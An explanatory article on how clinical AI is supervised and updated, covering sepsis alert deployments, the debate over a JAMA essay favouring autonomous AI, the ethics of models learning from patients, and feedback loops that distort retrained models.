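# Human supervision of clinical AI and learning from real-world use

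## What it means for a clinical AI to be supervised and to learn from use

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that applies patterns from earlier patients' records to diagnosing, predicting or treating illness in new patients. Hospitals use it to read scans, rank patients by risk and warn staff when a patient is getting worse. It usually advises a clinician, who makes the decision. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want to keep it in that supportive role, but Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* rejects that position.

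Disputes about supervision usually mix two questions. One is whether an AI may act on a patient when no clinician has reviewed the case. The other is whether it may change, by learning from its use with patients, when nobody has reviewed the change. A hospital or regulator can allow either without allowing the other.

### A sepsis alert in San Diego

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. In December 2022, the emergency departments of UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that calculates every hour the risk that a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses laboratory results, vital signs, age, other illnesses and medication from the electronic health record. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how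 the alerts work. When the score crosses a threshold, a warning listing the main factors behind it appears the next time a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse picks one of three answers: no infection suspected, treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the physician immediately. The alert reaches the physician only if the nurse picks the third.

The nurse's judgement matters a good deal because, in earlier work, only about one alert in five was right at the threshold the team chose, which was set to catch 80% of sepsis cases. The two departments received some 235 alerts a month, and nurses said they would notify a physician about roughly 55% of them. During the first five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the team's statistical model predicted without the alert. The study compared periods before and after the launch without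 randomisation, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Any effect came from the software, nurses and physicians together.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a different arrangement at Duke University Hospital. A system called Sepsis Watch sends its output to a nurse on the rapid response team, which attends deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital. The nurse telephones the emergency physician about every patient who has sepsis or a high risk of it, and no patient goes onto the treatment list until the attending physician has independently confirmed the need. In a third arrangement, no one reviews the alert before the rapid response team is called. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng,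 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that summons the team automatically.

San Diego and Duke both keep a *human in the loop*, meaning a clinician must approve each output before it affects the patient. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. An AI is *autonomous* when it acts on a patient's case without any clinician reviewing it. These terms describe a step in care better than a whole product. In the automatic summons, for example, the software calls the team by itself, but the team still decides on treatment.

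Human supervision does not guarantee scrutiny. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A San Diego nurse who forwarded every alert, for example, would only add a delay. *Deskilling*, the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on AI, happens more slowly. Staff who come to wait for the alert may get worse at spotting sepsis without it, which would also make them worse at judging whether the alert is right.

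### Decisions, data and updates

People can supervise a clinical AI system at three points. Someone can approve a decision about a patient, experts can check the data the system learns from, and a developer or regulator can approve each new version.

Both hospitals began with *shadow deployment*, running an AI on real cases and recording its outputs but keeping them out of care. In San Diego, a team of physicians reviewed the silent alerts in real time, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. During Duke's three-month silent period, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases 72 hours after the event to validate the alert threshold. Duke told these reviewers to contact the inpatient team if they saw a patient who needed immediate action, so the silent test could still affect care.

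Much of this checking concerns *labels*, the recorded answers (sepsis or no sepsis) used to train or test a model. The San Diego study counted a patient as septic partly because of a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so the label depends on what clinicians chose to order. According to Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026), the device's maker tested this commercial sepsis alert on 7,732 hospital stays and combined computer-assisted labelling with physician review to determine which stays involved sepsis.

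The widely used Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, that figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had picked up the clinicians' suspicion from the data rather than the patients' physiology. A clinician approving its alerts one at a time would struggle to notice this, since the alerts would tend to agree with what they already thought.

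The remaining point of supervision is the *update*, when a new version of a model replaces the old one, whether the developer releases it or the system makes it automatically. Models need updates partly because of *drift*, a change in performance that occurs when patients, practice or equipment change but the model stays the same. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a system for predicting acute kidney injury that became less accurate as disease patterns shifted. To catch drift, the San Diego team tracks the typical values of every input and checks COMPOSER's accuracy every two weeks. The team plans to retrain the model if performance drops below set thresholds, but had not yet needed to when it published.

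Boussina and colleagues call this a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP), borrowing a term from device regulation. There, the plan is authorised with a device and lists future changes the maker may carry out without a new application. At Duke, a committee of nursing, physician and administrative leaders approves changes.

For a commercial device, the maker and the regulator share the task. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees devices both before it allows them on the market (*premarket*) and afterwards (*postmarket*). The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health alert on 30 April 2026. *510(k) Premarket Notification* (FDA, 2026) lists no authorised PCCP for the alert, so the company must decide for each change whether it needs a new application. Even when it doesn't need one, the clearance letter requires the company to review, approve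 and document the change itself. Regulators may also choose not to enforce a legal requirement, which is called *enforcement discretion*. A product can therefore be on sale with the regulator's knowledge but without an authorisation required by law.

None of these checks can replace another. A nurse may approve every alert from a model even though nobody examined its latest version. A model may also treat patients without anyone checking its individual decisions, even if a committee vets each new version.

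### Acting alone and changing alone

In *Is the Algorithm Good in a Bad World*, a commentary on conversational AI for mental health, Youssef, Abràmoff and Char separate two design choices: whether a tool should be "locked" or "continuously learning", and whether it should be "autonomous" or "assistive". A *locked model* has parameters (the internal numbers that training sets) and settings (such as an alert threshold) that do not change while it is in use. Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues (2022) offer a practical test in *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*: a locked algorithm consistently gives the same output for the same input. An *adaptive model* changes in response to data gathered while it is in use.

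The two choices give four combinations. The examples in the adaptive column are designs from the literature, because adaptive systems are much rarer in practice. One example is from *Applications of continual learning machine learning in clinical practice* (Lee and Lee, 2020).

| | Locked | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistive** | COMPOSER after its launch: a nurse judges each alert, and the team had not retrained the model when it published | A diagnostic model that advises a physician and keeps updating as experts grade the new images (Lee and Lee) |
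| **Autonomous** | A system that detects diabetic eye disease in primary care offices, with its learning switched off | A hypothetical system that sets each patient's dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, and revises its own dosing from the results (*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*) |

A clinical AI may be allowed to act alone in only some cases. ChestLink, a European system, analyses chest X-rays without a radiologist, but it may issue reports by itself only for healthy patients (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, *Who moved my scan?*, 2025). Any X-ray that looks abnormal goes to a person.

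Models in the locked column are not always safer. A locked model can keep giving wrong answers because its training data is outdated, and according to *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* it could then do more harm than an adaptive one. But because a locked model doesn't change after testing, its test results still describe how it behaves in use. If evaluators find an error in a locked autonomous system before release, they know it would have recurred on every similar patient, and they can fix it. An adaptive assistive system can develop an error that evaluators never saw, but a clinician has a chance to catch it before it affects the patient. Adaptive autonomous systems, in the bottom right cell, have neither protection, so they attract most of the worry and, from people who expect the largest gains, most of the hope.

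### What "learning from use" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different things, and they differ in how many patients a bad lesson can reach.

A device may adjust to a single patient. Medical Economics reports a randomised trial from 2023 in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose physicians adjusted it. In a design of this kind, a mistake harms only one person. A program that recommends a new dose because the blood sugar reading has changed may still be a locked model, since the rule is the same and only the input differs. It becomes adaptive once it revises its estimate of how this patient responds to insulin.

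Retraining in batches changes the model for every patient. The developer gathers data from many patients, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it. The model stays locked between releases. The San Diego plan provides for this approach. An error learned in retraining reaches every patient, but only if testing misses it. Lee and Lee note that retraining on the full data takes a lot of computing and that hospitals may lack the consent to keep reusing old records. They think methods that train only on new data are probably more realistic in health care.

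Such methods make continuous learning possible, in which the model keeps changing as cases arrive. The main technical danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, where new information overwrites what the model already knew and performance drops abruptly. Lee and Lee sort the possible designs by where the correction comes from:

- Experts grade each new case by hand, and the model updates on their answers. This is slow, but the model's performance while it learns does not directly affect patients.
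- The system waits for the outcome, such as whether the patient died within three months, and compares it with the prediction. Care goes on as before, so the risk is again low.
- The model chooses the treatment and learns from the result. Here an erroneous version can hurt people, and there is no separate set of data on which to test its safety, because the model's own choices shape the outcomes.

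That last difficulty is an example of a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs alter the data on which it is later trained or judged. Feedback loops also affect assistive tools. Sendak and colleagues expect them to complicate any retraining of Sepsis Watch, because if an alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning may look like a false alarm in the record.

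The newest kind involves *language-model agents*, programs in which a model trained on text plans a task and uses other tools to carry it out. *Beyond autonomy* counts learning from feedback among their defining abilities. One way to build this in is to let the agent store notes on past cases and consult them when a similar patient appears. The model's parameters don't change, so an inspector who checked only those would consider it locked. But a new note might change the advice the same patient gets from one day to the next, so the agent as a whole is adaptive by the test of same input, same output. A regulator who watches only for retraining would miss this. (Language models can also vary their answers at random, which is not learning.) One advantage of written notes over retraining is that a person can read a bad note and delete it.

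### Why the aims conflict

Human review limits how much a clinical AI can learn from use, but it also supplies labels to learn from. If a clinician must approve every output, the system can do only as much as clinicians have time to check. When experts must also label every new case, their labelling becomes what Lee and Lee call the rate-limiting step. Requiring approval for updates can stop learning altogether. Raz and colleagues report that many systems have their learning ability shut down at deployment to avoid a fresh FDA approval, "thus removing the risk along with the potency". *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) shows how review can help a system learn. It describes TREWS, a sepsis alert that fired 31,591 times at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of those alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of the ones they evaluated,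 producing about 28,000 expert verdicts that a later version could learn from. The value of these verdicts depends on how much attention clinicians give them. When automation bias leads a clinician to defer to the model, the model's own output is recorded as an expert label. When clinicians ignore an alert, they provide no label, and at one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

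## The arguments for less supervision and for keeping it

People who want less supervision of clinical AI rely on four premises:

1. A locked model learns nothing from the patients it treats, so it repeats its mistakes until someone releases a new version.
2. Patients suffer, and some die, while a system that would have helped them waits for approval.
3. There are too few clinicians to check every output, and many patients cannot reach the right clinician at all.
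4. When an AI is better at a task than the clinician reviewing it, the review makes care worse.

Only the premise about locked models directly concerns learning. The shortage of clinicians and the weakness of reviewers are reasons to let an AI act alone, but someone could accept both and still insist that every model stay locked. Delay can support either change, because a hospital may be waiting for permission to remove a reviewer or to install an update.

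### The JAMA essay

The most prominent case for letting AI act alone is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that the medical journal JAMA published in August 2026. Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House health policy adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla.

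The essay almost certainly appeared on 17 August, though accounts differ. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) both give 14 August, but they share a fact-checker and whole sentences, so they count as one source. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) gives 17 August. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* dates the essay to a Monday, which fits the 17th but not the 14th, a Friday. In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, written on 25 August, Southwick (2026) places the essay in the previous week, which also fits the 17th.

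A review of research published since January 2024 on AI in medicine concludes that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, already match or beat licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks.

| Task | Evidence the authors cite | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the relevant information from the patient | In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's AMIE system favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, against 50% for physicians | Medical Economics |
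| Listing the possible diagnoses | OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases; 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset | Medical Economics |
| Choosing tests | On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, and its tests cost $2,396 per case against $2,963 | Physicians Practice |
| Prescribing treatment that follows guidelines | AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of the simulated consultations, against 37% for primary care physicians | epocrates |
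| Managing chronic disease | The randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted patients' insulin | Medical Economics |

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, as the papers acknowledge. The physicians in the Microsoft comparison also had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The strongest exception is a study of 461 real patients at Cedars-Sinai, in which an AI questioned each patient online and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were rated optimal in 77.1% of cases, compared with 67.1% for the physicians, who had access to the AI's advice. But according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same study, the setting was virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary. The AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and the physicians who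 rated the answers knew which were the AI's.

The authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That objection is reasonable, but epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced those in the studies the authors rely on. The newer results do support the authors' case. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that took histories, ordered tests and made diagnoses in a simulated hospital built from real emergency records. It was right in 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists. However, another AI played the patient, and a diagnosis counted as right if it matched the one the hospital's staff had recorded.

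Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. Southwick quotes Neal Khosla as saying Curai's mission was to prove AI "could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine". TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Vinod Khosla spent years telling a sceptical Emanuel that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035. Curai still keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases.

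### When a reviewer makes things worse

The essay's most disputed claim is that once AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, adding a physician "in (or on) the loop" to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and the example of chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers. It attributes the worse results to deskilling and *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. About 75% of studies on the subject find such aversion, and it is strongest among experts. Radiology is an exception for now, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists.

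Emanuel explained the idea to Southwick with a hypothetical AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Some simple algebra shows when he would be correct. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also overrules a share *f* of its right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

*c*(1 − *p*) > *f* *p*.

When *p* is 99.9%, even a reviewer who catches every mistake lowers accuracy if they overrule more than one in 999 right answers. If the AI is right only 90% of the time, the same reviewer can overrule up to one in nine right answers without lowering accuracy. The claim can therefore be true of an excellent system without being true of a merely good one.

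The formula gives all errors equal weight, though some do more harm than others. A reviewer who stops one fatal dose but causes ten harmless delays has saved a life while lowering the system's accuracy. To decide whether to keep a reviewer, a hospital needs to know how harmful the errors are that the reviewer prevents and causes, which scores on diagnostic cases don't measure. The hospital could also limit the reviewer to vetoing dangerous orders, so that the reviewer would overrule fewer good answers.

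The authors predict that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real medical use "in some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This is a prediction about readiness, and they say that liability, regulation and payment all need to change first. The title of Emanuel (2026), *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, uses the narrower "some". A report summarised by Axios gives a slower forecast, in which humans would stay in the loop on decisions for another five years while automated systems take over jobs such as refilling prescriptions. Within a decade, regulators would approve systems that make clinical decisions alone in "well-defined, lower-risk scenarios".

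Even if the essay is right about all five tasks, it doesn't follow that an AI should update itself without review. The case for removing the reviewer depends on *p* being high, and researchers measured *p* on a particular version of a system. After an update, nobody knows *p* until someone tests the new version. If *p* has fallen from 99.9% to 90%, the reviewer the hospital removed would now be useful. Someone who accepts the JAMA argument therefore has more reason to want each update checked, since no clinician would be there to catch the new version's mistakes.

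### Replies to the essay

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a physician, questions what the studies measure. He uses a standard division of health care quality into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do, such as taking a good history and following guidelines) and outcomes (what happens to patients). He argues that decades of work on improving hospitals have shown that better processes do not necessarily mean better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI decision-support system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial shows that better processes can leave outcomes unchanged, and most of the essay's evidence is about processes. It doesn't show that AI acting alone would also fail to help, because the AI in the trial was advising clinicians.

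Eric Topol, whom Southwick quotes, similarly said that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". An internist writing in The Blaze (*AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does*, 2026) objects that none of the studies is a randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial at several hospitals with hard clinical endpoints. This standard is partly misplaced, since it is hard to imagine a placebo for a diagnosis, but the demand for hard endpoints is fair. Even the insulin trial's main result was how quickly patients reached the right dose, which is not a hard endpoint.

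Emanuel agrees that AI needs testing in real clinics and says the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding those tests back. Regulators want evidence that developers can't easily collect without permission. Shadow deployment can provide some of this evidence, but it can't show how patients would have fared if the AI had treated them.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts the essay's main premise for cases where someone has already assembled the facts. He doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, citing an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the laypeople were passing on someone else's symptoms, so "the worst headache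 of my life" could reach the AI as "a bad headache", whereas a real patient would have described it properly. They may be right about that study, but apart from simulated consultations with AMIE, their best counterexample is the Cedars-Sinai study, in which the complaints were simple.

Wachter also warns against what he calls the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to put doormen out of work, but doormen also did other things, such as taking in parcels and listening to complaints. Similarly, doctors tell patients that they are dying and help them choose between treatments. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. The two sides are closer than they sound, because a hospital could keep doctors for the conversations that Wachter values and still stop asking them to approve every diagnosis.

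### The cost of waiting

Emanuel has also argued that caution does harm. The Blaze quotes his essay in *The Atlantic*, where he says that ignoring the evidence "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health". In their reply to Wachter, he and Baker-Butler cite about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and say that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs that geriatricians consider inappropriate. They compare supervised AI to human-driven cars with automatic safety features, and say such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

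The number of lives lost to a delay is the number of patients affected multiplied by the difference between their risk of death under present care and under the AI. The figures on misdiagnosis cover only present care, and they set an upper limit on the wrong diagnoses AI could prevent. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose, so even that limit is uncertain. The risk under autonomous AI is known far less well, and if it is higher than under present care, the delay would save lives. For now, the argument about lives lost to delay is a good reason to run real trials quickly, but a much weaker reason to skip them.

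The argument for less supervision is stronger where no suitable doctor is available. Wachter told Axios that AI could do better when a patient has no access to a specialist. The conversation was about a journalist's mother with amyloidosis, a rare disease that most doctors have seldom or never seen. She eventually reached a specialist, but many patients wouldn't. For them, an AI needs only to be better than a local emergency department or a long wait, not better than an expert. The amount of care involved could be large. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of outpatient care in the United States.

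The shortage of doctors also raises a question of fairness. Wachter expects the best care to come from physicians working with AI, and AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class". Removing human review first where doctors are scarce would give the poorest patients the least tested kind of care if he's right, but would make them the first to get the best care available if Emanuel is right.

### The case for supervision

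The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI assists physicians. In the week the JAMA essay appeared, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework that keeps physicians responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and the patient's own goals. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also wants AI kept in a supportive role. Its president, Jan Carney, said in the Washington Examiner's *Will AI destroy or enhance healthcare?* that care depends on a relationship between patient and physician. Both bodies represent physicians, so they have an interest in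 the outcome, as the Khoslas do.

Their positions concern decisions about individual patients, but another argument for supervision is about scale. Copies of a model all make the same mistakes, whereas doctors' mistakes vary, so a faulty update can reach every patient at once. Suppose an update causes one extra death per 10,000 patients, and 200 hospitals each use the system on 500 patients a day. The update would kill ten people a day, but each hospital would see one extra death about every 20 days, which its staff would probably attribute to chance. A clinician approving cases one at a time might not notice either. The best protection would be to test the update beforehand and then pool results from all the hospitals.

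Developers could let each hospital's copy learn separately, which would confine an error to one hospital. But the copies would then grow different, and a test of one would reveal little about the others.

Rare harms are also easy to miss in a test of average accuracy. The specialists who reviewed MIRA's recommendations found no dangerous drug interactions. When a test of *n* cases finds no harmful events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Even if the specialists reviewed 500 cases, as many as one in 167 patients could be exposed to a dangerous interaction. Doctors don't pass a stricter test before they can prescribe, but each doctor treats far fewer people than a widely used system would.

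STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that relaxed FDA guidance from January 2026 could let many generative AI tools reach clinics without the agency vetting them. The clinician using such a tool may then be the first independent person to check it.

### Who answers for the harm

If an AI acts alone and harms a patient, someone has to explain what happened and compensate the family. Today's rules assume a clinician was supervising. Physicians Practice notes that nobody has settled how the practice, the physician and the vendor would divide the blame when an autonomous or lightly supervised tool misdiagnoses someone. Emanuel himself says autonomous systems will inevitably make mistakes and that someone must be responsible for them.

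Having a doctor supervise the AI gives the patient someone to sue, but this may be unfair to the doctor. In an interview excerpted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts that the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asked whether it is fair for a physician to be sued when an AI goes wrong, if it was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it. Imamu Tomlinson, an emergency physician who runs a national health care company, argues in Tom's Guide's *AI could transform healthcare* that clinicians and the organisations deploying AI should share accountability. He would still never let AI decide alone on life-altering treatment or on withdrawing care.

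Accountability is a strong reason to require that someone be answerable for an AI's decisions before it acts alone, but a weaker reason to have a clinician approve every case, since the law could make the developer or the hospital liable instead. If reviewers can't realistically detect the AI's errors, requiring their approval shifts the blame to them without making patients safer.

Updates make a system harder for doctors to supervise, because what a doctor learned about its weaknesses last year may no longer apply. Even an update that improves the system can lead to mistakes if the doctor keeps overruling answers that are now right. Whoever is responsible for a decision therefore needs to know which version of the system produced it and what has changed.

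### Learning from patients as research on patients

A clinician who approves each decision protects the patient in front of them, but that approval doesn't cover using the patient's data to train the system to treat other people. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024) argues that this continuing training is medical research and that the patients are research subjects. Because the argument is about training, it applies to an adaptive system even if a doctor reviews every output, but not to a locked system that acts alone.

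They begin with the Belmont Report, a 1978 American statement of research ethics. It defines clinical practice as care designed solely to benefit the individual patient, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and produce general knowledge. They argue that training a model before release is research, and that training it further on new patients is essentially the same process. The patient would usually benefit as much from a copy of the model that didn't learn from them, so the learning is for other people.

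Learning from real-world use also gives developers a reason to put the product ahead of the patient. A company whose system improves with use might encourage doctors to use it when a patient doesn't need it, especially if that patient has a rare condition and therefore valuable data. Patients may also undergo extra tests or visits to supply the system with labels. The exception is a device that learns from one patient only to treat that patient, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its owner's seizures. The conflict returns if the company uses what the device learns to improve other people's devices.

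If the argument is right, an ethics board would have to review an adaptive system before patients used it, and patients would have to give written consent by default. Doctors often run diagnostic tests without formal consent, so this requirement could make some diagnostic tools too expensive to use. Boards could accept spoken consent or waive consent where the risk is low, and Sparrow and colleagues expect them to decide case by case. American privacy law permits research on de-identified records without each patient's authorisation, but some systems may not be able to learn from such records.

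Consent may not be enough when hospitals pool their data. A model trained on the pooled data can improve on average while getting worse for a minority, so some patients would take on the risks of research that leads to worse treatment for people like them. Sparrow and colleagues think this would be very hard to justify.

The main reply is that medicine has a duty to learn, because today's patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier ones, and a hospital that doesn't learn from the care it gives fails future patients. Supporters of the *learning healthcare system*, in which every hospital routinely produces knowledge as it treats patients, say that oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits rather than on whether someone labels it research. Sparrow and colleagues answer that even within such a system, activities that put extra burdens on patients may need research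 protocols.

The duty to learn is a good reason not to leave models locked forever. But a hospital can fulfil it by retraining in batches and testing each version, so it doesn't require learning without review. As a compromise, Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting a limited number of devices learn continuously, treating their patients as research subjects, and then passing the improvements on to other devices. Regulators would still have to decide how to approve what those devices had learned.

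## Theory and simulation of models retrained on their own effects

Duke's team expected a feedback loop to complicate any retraining of Sepsis Watch. The same problem arises for any model trained on the outcomes of patients it has helped to treat. The model prompts treatment, the treatment changes what happens to the patient, and the changed outcome becomes a label for the next version. Researchers worked out most of the theory between 2018 and 2023, using mathematics and simulations on old records, and have only just begun to follow it up with data from a working hospital.

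### A sepsis alert that undoes itself

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 will deteriorate from sepsis without early treatment. An alert flags 170 patients, including 80 of those 100, and early treatment prevents deterioration in 60% of the 80. Any alert that works will similarly reduce the number of deteriorations recorded among the patients it flags.

| | Patients | Deteriorate without the alert | Deteriorate with the alert |
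|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 80 (47%) | 32 (19%) |
| Not flagged | 830 | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 52 |

The flagged patients are as ill as before, but their recorded risk has fallen from 47% to 19% because the alert prevented 48 deteriorations. A new version trained on these records estimates such patients' risk at 19%. If the hospital warns staff only when the estimated risk reaches 20%, the new version stops flagging these patients, staff treat them late again, and the 48 deteriorations are no longer prevented.

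In general, the recorded risk is *r*(1 − *e*), where *r* is the patient's risk without early treatment and *e* is the share of deteriorations that treatment prevents. If the alert threshold is 20% and treatment prevents 60% of deteriorations, the retrained model no longer flags any patient whose untreated risk is below 50%. Among equally ill patients, those whom treatment helps most lose the alert first.

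How quickly the damage occurs depends on how the developer retrains. If the developer adds each new batch of records to the old ones, the patients from before the launch keep the average up. In this example, the risk would take about two dozen batches of equal size to fall below 20%. But old records become outdated, which is the usual reason for retraining.

Once the new version stops flagging these patients, the next batch of records shows a 47% risk again, so the following version restores the alert. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), by Liley and colleagues, analyses the general problem. When staff act on a score, the score becomes one of the causes of the outcome, so a replacement fitted to the new records gives the wrong risks once the old score is gone. Repeated updates may swing between two values, as they do here, or settle on a value that predicts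 the score's own effect. In both cases, the values don't estimate how ill the patient would become without help.

Routine monitoring of the same records would wrongly suggest that the alert had become less accurate. Before the launch, the alert identified 80 of 100 deteriorations, and 47% of its alerts were right. Afterwards, it appeared to identify only 32 of 52 (62%), and only 19% of its alerts appeared right. A hospital that retrains whenever accuracy drops below a set level, as UC San Diego plans to do with COMPOSER, could therefore retrain an alert because it is helping to prevent deteriorations. This is more likely when the label is an outcome that successful treatment prevents, such as death or transfer to intensive care. It is less likely with San Diego's label, which depends partly on the tests and antibiotics that clinicians order, because a patient treated early may still receive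 them.

### Recovering the true risk

The most direct remedy is to withhold the alert from a few patients at random and observe their outcomes. Suppose the hospital does this for 17 of the 170 flagged patients. About eight of them deteriorate, which brings the estimated risk without an alert back to 47%. Early treatment would have prevented about five of those eight deteriorations.

The estimate is also rough, since eight out of 17 patients is compatible with a true risk of about 25% to 70%. That whole range is above the 20% threshold, which justifies keeping the alert on, but it is too wide to distinguish a 40% risk from a 55% one.

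Withholding alerts leads to five avoidable deteriorations, compared with the 48 that return if a retrained model drops the alert. However, the hospital could also avoid those 48 by not retraining, which does no harm at first. Withholding is therefore justified only if the hospital has some reason to think the present model is failing, perhaps because its patients have changed. It is easiest to defend when nobody knows yet whether the alert helps, and very hard to defend once a trial has shown that the alert saves lives. The harm also depends on whether staff still examine patients as usual when alerts are withheld. If they do, a nurse may spot sepsis without the alert, and there will be fewer than five avoidable deteriorations.

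A hospital can reduce the harm from withholding alerts by withholding them mainly near the threshold. Among 17 patients with an untreated risk of 20%, about three would deteriorate, and treatment would have prevented two of those cases. The decision to alert is also most in doubt for these patients. Sparrow and colleagues argue that learning from patients is research. Their argument is especially strong here because the patients who go without an alert run a risk for the benefit of others. An ethics board should therefore review the plan beforehand.

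The hospital could instead collect comparison data while it introduces the model. In a cluster-randomised trial, randomly chosen caregivers get the model and the others don't. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) call this the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy. If the hospital couldn't have launched the model everywhere at once anyway, the trial doesn't take the alert away from anyone.

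Another approach withholds nothing, and instead the hospital records who received treatment and estimates what would have happened without it. If treatment prevents 60% of deteriorations, dividing the recorded 19% by 0.4 gives 47% again. But if the hospital wrongly assumes that treatment prevents 40%, it will calculate a risk of 31%, and if it assumes 80%, it will calculate 94%. The alert stays on under all three estimates, but two of them would mislead a clinician who relied on the number.

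Hospitals would also struggle to estimate the effect of treatment from their own records. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, which makes treatment look less useful than it is. If they treat every flagged patient, there are no untreated flagged patients to compare them with. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) consider some of Liley's proposals impractical because they require a model of the interventions. They look instead for changes that engineers can make to ordinary retraining.

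### Wrong predictions that come true

A wrong prediction can lead to care that makes it look right, the reverse of the sepsis example, where treatment made a correct prediction look wrong. Adam and colleagues give the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill. Clinicians switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the record. The same team had simulated this kind of loop in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020).

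They call the result *error amplification*, in which a model's errors corrupt the labels and each update reinforces the errors. Imagine that the 170 flagged patients are in intensive care and the model predicts death instead of sepsis. Eighty of them would die in any case and 90 would not. If staff stop treating everyone the model flags, all 170 die and every flag appears correct. With the 20 deaths the model missed, the next version learns from 190 deaths, nearly half of which the model caused.

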